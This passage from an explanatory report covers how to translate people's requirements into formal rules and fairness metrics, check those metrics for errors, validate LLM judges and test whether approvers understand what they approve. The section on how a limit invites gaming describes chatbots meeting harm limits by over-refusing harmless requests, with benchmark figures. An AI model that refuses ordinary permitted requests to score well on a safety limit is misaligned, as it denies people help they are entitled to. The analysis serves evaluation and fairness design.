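Whoever writes the calibration set also decides which formulas count as correct. In one instruction, the robot had to avoid a region until it reached a certain street "while" making a delivery. Sundarsingh and colleagues found two reasonable formulas for this instruction and counted as correct only the one they had intended. They acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if the eventual user reads such sentences differently.

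In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (November 2026) ask a language model for ten complete formulas, group those with the same logical meaning, and rank the groups by size. The program then tries to build a vehicle controller that satisfies the formulas from the top few groups all at once, and abstains if it can't. Combining formulas makes the rule stricter without weakening the guarantee. The method doesn't need to find the exact formula, because the vehicle still meets the intended requirement as long as the combined formula allows nothing that the intended one forbids.

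The program uses a calibration set of 300 requirements to choose the number of groups. To keep the risk at or below 15%, it picks the smallest number for which at most 44 of the 300 would lead to a controller that might violate what the user meant. That number was three. On 826 other requirements, the program issued a controller in 84.55% of cases, and in 13.49% of all cases it issued one that might have violated what the user meant. The risk was 22.68% when the researchers used a single formula from the same model. With a limit of 10%, the program abstained every time.

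This guarantee has the same weakness as one that counts No Solution Found as acceptable. The 13.49% is a share of all cases, including those in which the program abstained. Among the controllers it issued, about 16% might have violated the requirement, exceeding the 15% limit.

A stricter rule isn't always safer. Suppose some translations of the helpline rule say "if" and others say "only if". A chatbot that satisfies both has to withhold the helpline from everyone who hasn't mentioned self-harm, including someone who says there is no point in going on. Bayat and Jungers' method would count this as a success even if the charity had meant just "if", because the chatbot still does everything the "if" version requires.

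The risk of a wrong translation also adds to the failure probability $\delta$. If the translation has a 15% chance of leading to a violation and $\delta$ is 5%, the chance of approving a system that violates what the person meant could be as high as 20%.

Both guarantees hold only if new requirements come from the same source as the calibration set, and someone has to write a few hundred correct formulas to create that set. A company that translates thousands of similar instructions for its delivery robots could do this. A hospital with five rules for a diagnostic tool has too few to build its own set, and the guarantees would not hold if it borrowed one made from robot instructions. For a small number of important rules, it makes more sense to ask the person what they meant.

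### Asking about the case that separates two translations

People who can't write a formula can usually judge an example, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) relies on this. Its program compares its current formula with an alternative by looking for a sequence of events that only one of them allows. The user then says whether that sequence is acceptable and, if able, also answers questions in ordinary language. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the alternative without asking the user anything.

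In one example, the current formula says that a delivery must follow every pickup. The program shows the user a robot that makes two pickups and then one delivery. The formula allows this because the delivery follows both pickups. The user rejects it, presumably because the robot should deliver the first item before collecting another.

An interviewer can use the same idea without special software:

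1. Get several translations, from different people or models or from repeated attempts. Add the "if" and "only if" readings of each condition, and every plausible timing, even if nobody has proposed them.
2. Discard translations that mean the same thing as another.
3. For two that remain, find a short, realistic case that one allows and the other forbids.
4. Describe the case in ordinary words, without showing the formulas, and ask whether the system broke the rule.
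5. Drop every translation that gives a different answer from the person's, and repeat until only one is left.
6. Keep the cases and the answers, so that whoever changes the formula later can check it against them.

For the helpline rule, the interviewer might have four translations. A requires the reply after any mention of self-harm to show the helpline. B is the same as A but also forbids showing the helpline at any other time. C requires the helpline only at some point before the conversation ends. D is A without "always", so it covers only the first message.

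| Case | A | B | C | D | The charity's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with homework, and the helpline appears. | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Acceptable |
| A user mentions self-harm in the first message. The chatbot asks a question and shows the helpline one reply later. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Broke the rule |
| A user first mentions self-harm in the fifth message, and the helpline never appears. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Broke the rule |

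The first answer rules out B, the second C, and the third D, so three questions are enough and the charity doesn't have to look at a formula.

This works for numerical limits too. Suppose an employer agrees that the screening tool must not reject qualified older applicants "more than 10% more often" than qualified younger ones. One analyst takes this to mean ten percentage points, and another 1.1 times the younger group's rate. A tool that rejects 40% of qualified older applicants and 35% of qualified younger ones passes the first version, with $g$ at −0.05, because the gap is only five points. It fails the second because 40% is 1.14 times 35%. The interviewer can describe this tool to the employer and the applicants and ask whether it should pass.

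As in the search over tools, one careless answer can permanently rule out the right option. The method can also only find a meaning that at least one of the translations contains. If every translation leaves out battery charge, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

It also matters which case the interviewer asks about. A and B also differ on the user who says there is no point in going on, so the interviewer could have asked about that conversation instead of the homework one. A different charity might object to the helpline under homework questions but insist on it for that user. Then neither formula is right, and the charity has to say more precisely which messages should bring up the helpline.

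## Checking that the formula measures what was meant

A formula can have the right logic and the right sign and still calculate the wrong quantity. Such errors are easy to miss because the result looks like any other percentage.

Gathani and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 wrote analysis software directly from a question about how far a company must raise two kinds of advertising exposure to push sales above $950,000, counting only weeks with fewer than 15,000 views of a third kind. The software had a working screen with sliders and a heat map, which showed the target as out of reach. Nothing on the screen revealed that the code applied the 15,000 limit when calculating the starting values but not when training the model, or that it tried too narrow a set of increases. Software built from an explicit specification of the same question found increases that reached the target.

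Running the formula on an imaginary tool, which exposes a reversed sign, catches many of these errors too.

### Reversed conditions

Suppose the employer agrees that "the tool must invite at least 30% of older applicants". In the screening example, the tool invites 120 of 400 older applicants, or 30%, so it passes. But if an analyst writes the formula as the share of invited people who are older, the result is 120 of 420, or 28.6%, and the tool fails.

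The two figures are close only because the number of people invited happens to be near the number of older applicants. If twice as many younger people applied and the tool treated everyone as before, it would invite 600 younger applicants. The older share of invitations would fall to 120 of 720, or 17%, even though each older applicant had the same chance as before. A figure that changes when only the size of the other group changes is a sign of this error. Writing the limit as "out of every 100 older applicants, the tool invites at least 30" fixes it.

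Specialists make this mistake too. In a 2020 *Nature* comment, reprinted in NYU's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus illustrate demographic parity with a university that makes half of its offers to women. That satisfies demographic parity only if equal numbers of women and men apply. If 700 women and 300 men apply and each group gets 100 offers, the university accepts 14% of the women and 33% of the men.

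Sometimes both versions are legitimate. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high risk scores more often than white defendants. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that among defendants with high scores, Black and white defendants were equally likely to reoffend. A tool like COMPAS can't equalize both rates across groups that reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a disagreement about values conducted in mathematical terms. An interviewer who finds a reversed condition should therefore ask which version the person wants before correcting it.

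### Wrong denominators

The careers adviser's criterion limits how much more often the tool rejects qualified older applicants than qualified younger ones. An analyst might count the right people but divide by everyone in the age group. The first calculation below makes this mistake, and the second is correct:

$$\frac{100}{400} - \frac{140}{600} = 1.7 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \frac{100}{200} - \frac{140}{400} = 15 \text{ points}$$

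With a threshold of ten points, the tool passes easily on the first and fails on the second. The wrong denominator includes unqualified applicants, who make up a larger share of the older group, so it lowers that group's rate more and hides most of the gap.

Checking an extreme case reveals the error. If the tool rejected every qualified older applicant, the rate should be 100%, but the first formula gives 200 of 400, or 50%. The fix is to write out the denominator, "of the qualified applicants aged 50 or over", wherever the rate appears.

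### Ratios that use the wrong outcome or the wrong order

An employer promises that "older applicants will do at least four-fifths as well as younger ones". Its tool invites 90% of older applicants and 98% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.92, so it passes. But it rejects 10% of older applicants and 2% of younger ones, so older applicants are five times as likely to be turned away.

Always comparing rejection rates would not solve this. If a tool invites 1% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of invitation rates is 0.20, while the rejection rates of 99% and 95% look almost equal. A difference between groups is harder to see in the ratio for a common outcome than in the ratio for a rare one. The interviewer should show both outcomes as counts, such as 100 and 20 rejections per 1,000 applicants, and ask which outcome the complaint is about.

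Watkins and colleagues warn that replacing "yes" with "no" in the four-fifths ratio creates a different metric. But their algebra wrongly gives the new ratio as the reciprocal of the old one, which is the result of swapping the two groups. In this example, the reciprocal would be 1.09, while the actual ratio of rejection rates is 5.

Swapping the groups in the ratio is a separate error. In the screening example, the older group's selection rate divided by the younger group's is 0.60, which fails a minimum of 0.80. With the groups swapped, the ratio is 1.67, which passes. If the tool invited only 1% of older applicants, the swapped ratio would rise to 50 and look even better. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one prevents this.

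### Ten percent of what?

A hospital says an AI may be "no more than 10% worse" than its radiologists, who miss 5% of cancers. Like the employer's "10% more often", this could be relative to the miss rate, which allows the AI to miss 5.5%, or in percentage points, which allows 15%, nearly three times as many. It could also be relative to the radiologists' detection rate of 95%, which allows the AI to detect as few as 85.5% of cancers and miss 14.5%.

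The language model errors that Gathani and colleagues list include confusing relative with absolute changes and "change by" with "set to". The ratio between the absolute and relative limits is largest when the starting rate is low, as it often is for serious harms. The safest fix is to agree on counts: "Of every 1,000 cancers, the radiologists miss 50. May the AI miss 55, or 150?"

A similar slip can disable a constraint. If the software stores rates as numbers between 0 and 1 and someone types the threshold as 10 instead of 0.10, every tool passes, because no gap can be larger than 1.

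### Averages that hide a subgroup

Suppose a tool "must not put people at a disadvantage because of their age or sex", and the analyst limits the gap in invitation rates to ten points by age and ten points by sex. In this invented example, 400 qualified people apply, 100 in each combination:

| | Women invited | Men invited | Rate for the age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 60% |
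| Younger | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |
| Rate for the sex | 60% | 60% | |

The tool passes because both gaps are zero, but it invites older women half as often as older men. The usual sign of this problem is repeated complaints from one kind of person while every official figure looks fine.

The fix is to calculate the rate for each combination of attributes and limit the largest gap. Here that gap is 40 points, so $g$ is +0.30. Checking every combination becomes unreliable as attributes are added. Six attributes with two values each produce 64 groups, so 1,000 applications would leave about 16 people in each, too few for a reliable rate. It is better to ask people which combinations worry them and check those.

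### Baselines that contain the complaint

If the constraint is "the new version must be no worse for older applicants than the present one", then $g$ is the new figure minus the present one, as with the insulin policies. A new version can therefore pass while keeping the 15-point gap in false negative rates that the careers adviser was complaining about.

The test is to run the formula on the system that caused the complaint. If the system satisfies the formula, the formula doesn't express the complaint. The person should then choose a fixed limit, such as ten points by the end of the year, without reference to current performance.

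A baseline can also drift. If a constraint allows each release to be one point worse than the last, ten releases can widen the gap from 15 points to 25 while every one of them passes. Fixing the baseline to a named period, such as the first quarter of 2026, prevents this. A comparison with human recruiters can also drift if they start to follow the tool's rankings.

### Whether the measure captures the concept

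All of these errors are visible in the arithmetic. A harder problem arises when the arithmetic is right but the data measure something other than what was meant. Nobody can directly observe whether a person is qualified or how much care a patient needs, so an analyst has to use a proxy, something measurable that is supposed to track the concept. Jacobs and Wallach use the term construct validity for how well a measure captures the intended concept.

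Whether a formula measures what was meant is a separate question from whether it is reliable, which means giving similar results for similar inputs. One model that was supposed to measure teachers' effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The jump strongly suggests that something was wrong, but a perfectly stable score could still measure the wrong thing.

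Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to the label "qualified", which recruiters assign in the screening example.

| Aspect | General question | Question about "qualified" |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Would a hiring manager accept a sample of the labels? |
| Content | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | Do recruiters count skills that people learned outside paid work? |
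| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Do people with the label also pass a practical test? |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Among equally skilled people, does the label follow graduation year? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Do people with the label do well once hired? |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what is already known about the concept? | Do people with training for this job get the label more often? |
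| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Do older people stop applying? |

These properties are matters of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach warn against treating them as yes-or-no tests. Convergent validity can also mislead, because two measures with the same flaw will agree.

Non-experts can contribute a lot to checking a formula if they see worked cases. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over one month. If an employer paid £1,000 on March 30 and the next £1,000 on April 29, the system could count £2,000 as one month's income and cut the person's benefits. Someone with an irregular payday could have spotted this problem from one example.

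### When cost stood in for need

A well-known case of a bad proxy comes from American health care, where health systems use prediction software to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. It was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

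The algorithm was fair when judged by cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The developers had also excluded race from the inputs. The algorithm would probably have satisfied a constraint requiring predictions of cost to be equally accurate for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Predicting costs more accurately therefore made the algorithm underestimate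 Black patients' needs more.

The researchers simulated a correction that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract describes this as an increase in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which literally means the share of Black patients who are selected and implies that nearly half of them would be. Based on the numbers in the article, that share would rise from roughly 4% to 12%.

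Changing the proxy also made a large difference. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. The second algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients, but its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. That seems a modest loss if the purpose is to help sick people.

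Counting conditions isn't a perfect measure of need either. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to this case. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify which of three recorded outcomes caused the least bias. The check could therefore require much less data, but AEquity can only compare outcomes that someone recorded.

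*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A nurse may find it easier to answer a more concrete version, such as "Could two equally sick patients have very different bills?"

### When a language model scores the violations

For a chatbot, the measure is often the share of conversations that break a rule. There are too many conversations for people to read, so developers use another language model as a judge. Its verdict is a proxy for what a careful person would decide. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines such judges using Jacobs and Wallach's aspects of validity.

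The choice of scorer can decide whether a system passes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a keyword rule measured the rate of one kind of information leak at 39.3%, while a language model judge measured it at 4.4%. If the limit were 10%, the system would pass only with the judge. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the keyword rule but acknowledge that their checks do not prove the judge correct.

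Even a good judge gives a distorted rate when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of the charity's conversations break the helpline rule, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. It will report

$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 = 5.85\%$$

so a chatbot well within the 3% limit fails. A judge that misses most violations has the opposite effect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from cases that people have labeled and using them to correct the result. If $p$ is the reported rate, $s$ the share of violations the judge catches and $f$ the share of acceptable conversations it flags, then

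$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 1\%$$

The error rates may change when the chatbot does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for several models without justification, so the charity should label new cases after a major update.

Judges' verdicts also depend on how the policy is worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges the same records of AI agents' behavior with differently worded policies. Rewording that kept the meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the judge again. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, so the judges did respond to the content. The four main judges were small, cheap models. For a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording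 changed no more verdicts than running it again. Still, 31% of the changes in its verdicts were on clear cases, and some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs.

A judge can give stable verdicts and still miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on scientific claims that might go beyond their evidence. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as a change of format. But they changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that, according to human annotators, made the claim overreach. They were especially likely to miss the removal of a hedge such as "may".

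These figures are about overclaiming and might not apply to safety violations, but the test is easy to copy. The charity could take 20 conversations in which the chatbot correctly showed the helpline, delete the helpline from each, and see how many the judge marks as violations. It could then change only the greeting and check that the verdicts stay the same.

A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" may also combine several concerns. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges' consistency differs between criteria, so checking a judge on violent content gives little evidence of how well it applies the helpline rule.

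### How a limit invites gaming

A measure may stop working once it becomes a limit, because people then have a reason to manipulate it. Jacobs and Wallach recount that when school districts used test-based scores to decide on resources and teachers' jobs, some schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test.

The easiest way for a chatbot to meet a limit on harmful answers is to answer less, and a chatbot that refuses every request produces none. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless requests, which were chosen to resemble harmful ones. A limit on harmful answers alone would reward this excessive refusal, though the results don't show that the developers were gaming the test.

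*UniSAFE* (2026) reports that most of GPT-5's non-harmful results on unsafe prompts were refusals. Refusing is often the right response to such prompts, but this result can't show how the model treats people who send safe ones.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score that rewards refusing harmful requests and penalizes refusing harmless ones. The score is useful for comparing models but risky as a limit. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a chatbot that refuses everything scores 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.66 for one that refuses half of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Separate limits on harmful answers and on refusals of harmless requests are safer.

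An employer can game a limit by changing who gets counted. Suppose the screening tool rejects 100 qualified older applicants, 60 of them because it can't read old licenses. The employer adds a notice that the form does not accept licenses issued before 1995, and those 60 people give up. The tool then rejects 40 of the 140 qualified older people who still apply, or 29%. That is lower than the younger group's 35%, so the tool now passes, although it invites the same older people as before. Counting everyone who starts the form brings the older group's rate back to 50%.

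Before approving a limit, people should ask what the easiest way to meet it would be. If they would object to that method, they need a second limit or a rule against it. Nobody will foresee every trick, so someone should also keep reading individual complaints after the figures look good.

### A checklist for non-experts

| Possible error | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Reversed condition | Should we count out of all older applicants, or out of everyone invited? |
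| Wrong denominator | Should unqualified applicants be part of this percentage? |
| Wrong outcome in a ratio | Is your complaint about too few invitations or too many rejections? |
| Upside-down ratio | If the tool invited almost no older people, should this number go up or down? |
| Relative or absolute change | If people miss 50 cases in 1,000, may the AI miss 55, or 150? |
| Hidden subgroup | Who could still be treated badly if the average looked fine? |
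| Baseline that contains the complaint | Would you be satisfied if nothing changed? |
| Poor proxy | Could two people with the same need get very different numbers? |
| Unreliable judge | Do you agree with the judge's verdicts on these 20 conversations? |
| Gaming by refusal | Would you accept a chatbot that passed by refusing ordinary requests? |
| Shrinking pool | Who might give up before anyone counts them? |

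## Checking that people understand what they approve

The checklist questions only help if the person answering them understands the rule. Suppose the careers adviser reads the finished fit criterion and approves it. The criterion may match what the adviser meant, but the adviser may also have approved it because they were tired, trusted the interviewer or misunderstood it.

Medicine also relies on signatures, and they are poor evidence of understanding. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a consent text for a minor diagnostic procedure and tested them on it with eight questions. People who were willing to sign scored about the same as those who were unwilling or unsure, so willingness to sign did not show who had understood the text. The test was easy, since most people scored well and nobody faced a real procedure.

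Asking "Do you have any questions?" isn't much better, because people who have misunderstood something often don't know it and so have no questions. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88% of research staff said they confirm that participants understand, mostly by asking whether they have questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that staff did not confirm understanding in nearly 83% of them.

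### How well people follow a fairness rule

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether non-experts can apply the rules that fairness metrics express. In their first survey, 147 people read a rule based on demographic parity and answered nine questions about it. The rule governed job offers, staff awards or lollipops for school art projects, depending on the version. One question asked how many of 200 female applicants should get offers if 10 of 100 male applicants do. Another asked whether the rule always lets a manager choose only the most qualified people. The average score was 6.2 out of 9, while random guessing would give about 4.

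The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules, this time with pictures. The rules were demographic parity, equalized odds and two versions of equal opportunity, one about qualified people who get no offer and one about unqualified people who do. The nine questions were a less consistent test of these rules, so the researchers dropped the worst ones for each rule, leaving four to eight. People averaged 53% correct on the remaining questions, compared with roughly 40% for guessing.

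The hardest rule was the false negative version of equal opportunity, which requires that equal shares of qualified men and qualified women receive no offer. Among people with the same education, scores were 11 points lower for this rule than for demographic parity. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why qualified candidates would not be hired. The true difference may be smaller, because only four questions remained for this rule and two of them had four options. Someone guessing every answer would score 37.5% on these questions and 43% on the ones for demographic parity.

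The careers adviser's criterion uses the same rate. An interviewer could state the share of qualified applicants invited alongside the share rejected, though Saha and colleagues did not test whether this makes the rule easier to follow.

Many people didn't try to apply the rule as written. In the second survey, half said they had used their own ideas of fairness, alone or combined with the rule. Those who combined the two averaged 47%, compared with 58% for those who used only the rule. People who rely on their own ideas of fairness may be approving the rule they would prefer instead of the one on the page.

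The test itself can contain mistakes. As printed, one question in the second survey explains "more qualified female applicants" as more women having low sales, although the survey defines qualified people as those with high sales. Whoever writes comprehension questions should try them out on a few people first.

### What this means for approval votes

People who understood the rule less well also objected to it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9 on comprehension, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. The pattern was the same in the second survey, but the correlation was only 0.11, so someone's opinion of the rule would barely help predict their score.

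Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may also see its trade-offs. Another explanation is that someone hurrying through a survey may tick "agree" and get the comprehension questions wrong, regardless of the rule's merits.

Either way, a count of approvals can mislead. Suppose 100 people vote on the adviser's criterion. Of the 50 who understand it, 20 approve, and of the 50 who don't, 35 approve. The employer can report 55% support, although most of those who understood the criterion rejected it. The correlation in the second survey is too weak to suggest this happens often. But an employer that reports a vote should also report how many voters understood the criterion, and how those people voted.

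### Confidence and professional experience

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an employer can't replace testing people by relying on human resources staff or by asking people whether they understand. The researchers built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job seekers. It displays four fairness metrics for each group and combines them into an overall score, using weights that the user can change. The data were artificial, and the researchers had built in disadvantages for women, older people and people who don't speak the local language.

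The researchers recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial, participants answered nine questions about the dashboard, used it for about 17 minutes and answered the same questions again. The median test score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. Questions involving the overall score carried 72% of the points, while those asking directly what a metric means carried 16%, so a result near 40% doesn't mean that people understood 40% of what the metrics measure. The first test also came after the tutorial, so the rise doesn't include anything people learned from the tutorial.

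Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their measured understanding (0.26), so people seem to have felt that they understood the dashboard because it looked familiar. Saha and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between confidence and score in their first survey and none in their second. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers on any measure.

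Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen. Of the other 28, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and only four named a wrong group. Those who succeeded understood the dashboard no better than the rest, but they had spent more time on the task. The dashboard displays the worst-scoring groups prominently, so people could find the answer without knowing what the scores meant. An employer therefore can't treat a correct answer to "Which group does worst?" as evidence that someone is ready to approve a formula.

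The way researchers ask also changes who appears to understand. Before using the dashboard, people answered a multiple-choice question about what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. Forty chose the right option, which said that if 10% of men get a suggestion, 7.5% of women do. Sixteen of the 40 then scored zero when asked to explain the ratio in their own words, with the options still visible, so some people can evidently recognize a definition without being able to explain it. But 11 of the 30 who had not chosen the right option got full marks for their explanation, which suggests that they understood the general idea but couldn't apply it to a number.

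Verheyden and colleagues seem to have misinterpreted the impact ratio themselves. They describe people as mistaken for thinking that a high ratio means the algorithm is fair, and they say it means the opposite. But by their own definition, a high ratio is fairer than a low one.

### Formal rules and the tendency to say yes

Rules about sequences of events are hard to check as well as hard to write. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge rules for a team of agents playing capture the flag on a grid. The agents had to bring back a flag without getting too close to an opponent. For each rule, participants chose one of three answers:

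- The rule is valid, because every plan that follows it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can follow it.
- The rule is invalid, because a plan can follow it and still lose.

On average, people were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules were valid. A person who saw that a rule was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

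People mostly made the more dangerous mistake of accepting invalid rules. They usually recognized valid rules, but when a rule allowed the agents to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A hospital that asks staff to approve a safety rule should expect the same tendency.

Participants saw each rule as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The English was a fairly literal translation of the symbols, so an ordinary sentence might still improve accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logic, tended to do somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

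Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic learned to write formal queries about an agent's behavior and interpret the results, although some ignored the constraints in a query. This was probably easier than approving a rule, because a query only returns examples of a behavior, while a person approving a rule has to consider everything it allows.

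### A procedure for checking understanding

Before the careers adviser signs, the interviewer could take these steps:

1. Put the text away and ask the adviser to explain the rule in their own words. Say that this tests the explanation and not the adviser, as Saha and colleagues told their participants.
2. Describe some tools and ask whether each one would pass. Include as many failures as passes, so that someone who always says yes gets half of them wrong.
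3. Describe a tool that passes but looks wrong, and ask whether it should pass.
4. Use counts of people instead of percentages throughout.

If the adviser makes a mistake, the interviewer explains the rule differently and tries again with new cases. These four cases would suit the second step:

| Qualified older applicants rejected | Qualified younger applicants rejected | Gap | Result | Mistake it can reveal |
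|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 5 points | Pass | Thinking that any gap breaks the rule |
| 80 of 200 | 100 of 400 | 15 points | Fail | Comparing totals instead of shares |
| 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −40 points | Pass | Thinking that the rule also protects younger applicants |
| 18 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 13 points | Fail | Looking only at whether few older people are rejected |

Someone guessing would get all four right one time in 16. The second case matters because examples with equal groups hide the difference between totals and shares. Verheyden and colleagues switched to unequal groups in their own explanations after a trial user misread a calculation.

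For the third step, the interviewer could describe a tool that rejects 90 of 100 qualified older applicants and 85 of 100 qualified younger ones. The gap is five points, so the tool passes. An adviser who expected it to fail has misunderstood the rule, but one who knew it would pass and thinks it shouldn't has found something missing from the rule. The interviewer can then add a limit on the false negative rate itself.

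Nine participants in the credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues said that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort, even with a researcher there to help. Verheyden and colleagues suggest holding several short sessions instead of one long one.

### Which steps researchers have tested

Restating has the best evidence, though all of it comes from health care, where staff call the method teach-back. A patient explains what they have just heard, the nurse or doctor corrects any mistakes, and the patient explains again. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and judged the method effective in 19, but rated only four of the 20 as high quality. In one study of 42 patients, 86% used an inhaler correctly after one round and all did after a second. In another, emergency patients remembered 82% of their discharge instructions with teach-back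 and 70% without it.

The effect may not last. In one of the diabetes studies, patients' recall was better immediately afterwards but not two weeks later, so people who vote on a rule weeks after a session should repeat the check. None of these studies tested teach-back on a fairness rule, and understanding what a formula permits is harder than remembering how to use an inhaler.

Researchers have used predictions to measure understanding but not to improve it. Saha and colleagues measured understanding this way with cases of six applicants. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short quizzes into a dashboard, which could ask, for example, whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. They haven't tested whether the quizzes help.

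The closest test of the third step had disappointing results. In *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants draw example paths before answering. They had to draw three winning paths to call a rule valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. Participants had only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

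| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with software checking each path | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. In the group without feedback, about a third of the paths didn't follow the rule. Three winning paths are also very weak evidence that no losing path exists. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

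Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such troublesome cases and show them to people. The procedure above is closer to this suggestion than to the experiment, because the interviewer supplies the case. The program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* already generates cases for people to judge, but it picks cases that one formula allows and another forbids. If both formulas allow something the person would hate, the program may never show it to them.

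There is strong evidence that people solve a related kind of problem more often when it is given in counts of people instead of percentages. Suppose that 40% of applicants are older and that the tool invites 30% of the older applicants and 50% of the younger ones. Few people can work out from these percentages what share of the invitations goes to older people. With the counts from the screening example, 120 older and 300 younger people invited, the answer is 120 out of 420. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved problems like this with probabilities and 24% did with counts. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports 20% with percentages and 39% with counts.

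Most people still failed when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of their participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Scores were also low in the second survey by Saha and colleagues, which used counts and pictures. Counts are worth using because they take no extra effort, but they don't replace the other steps.

Nobody has tested the four steps together. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several rules and asking which one is right, so that people who tend to say yes can't simply approve whatever they are shown. This change might work better than any of the four steps.

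### Should people who understand less have less influence?

Verheyden and colleagues propose that groups setting a shared fairness policy should give more weight to people who understand the metrics. They worry that someone with a strong opinion and a mistaken idea of a metric could lead a group to the wrong conclusion. They would use a short test to set the weights, because confidence and familiarity are poor guides to understanding. They did not try this out, and they call for research on how understanding affects group decisions.

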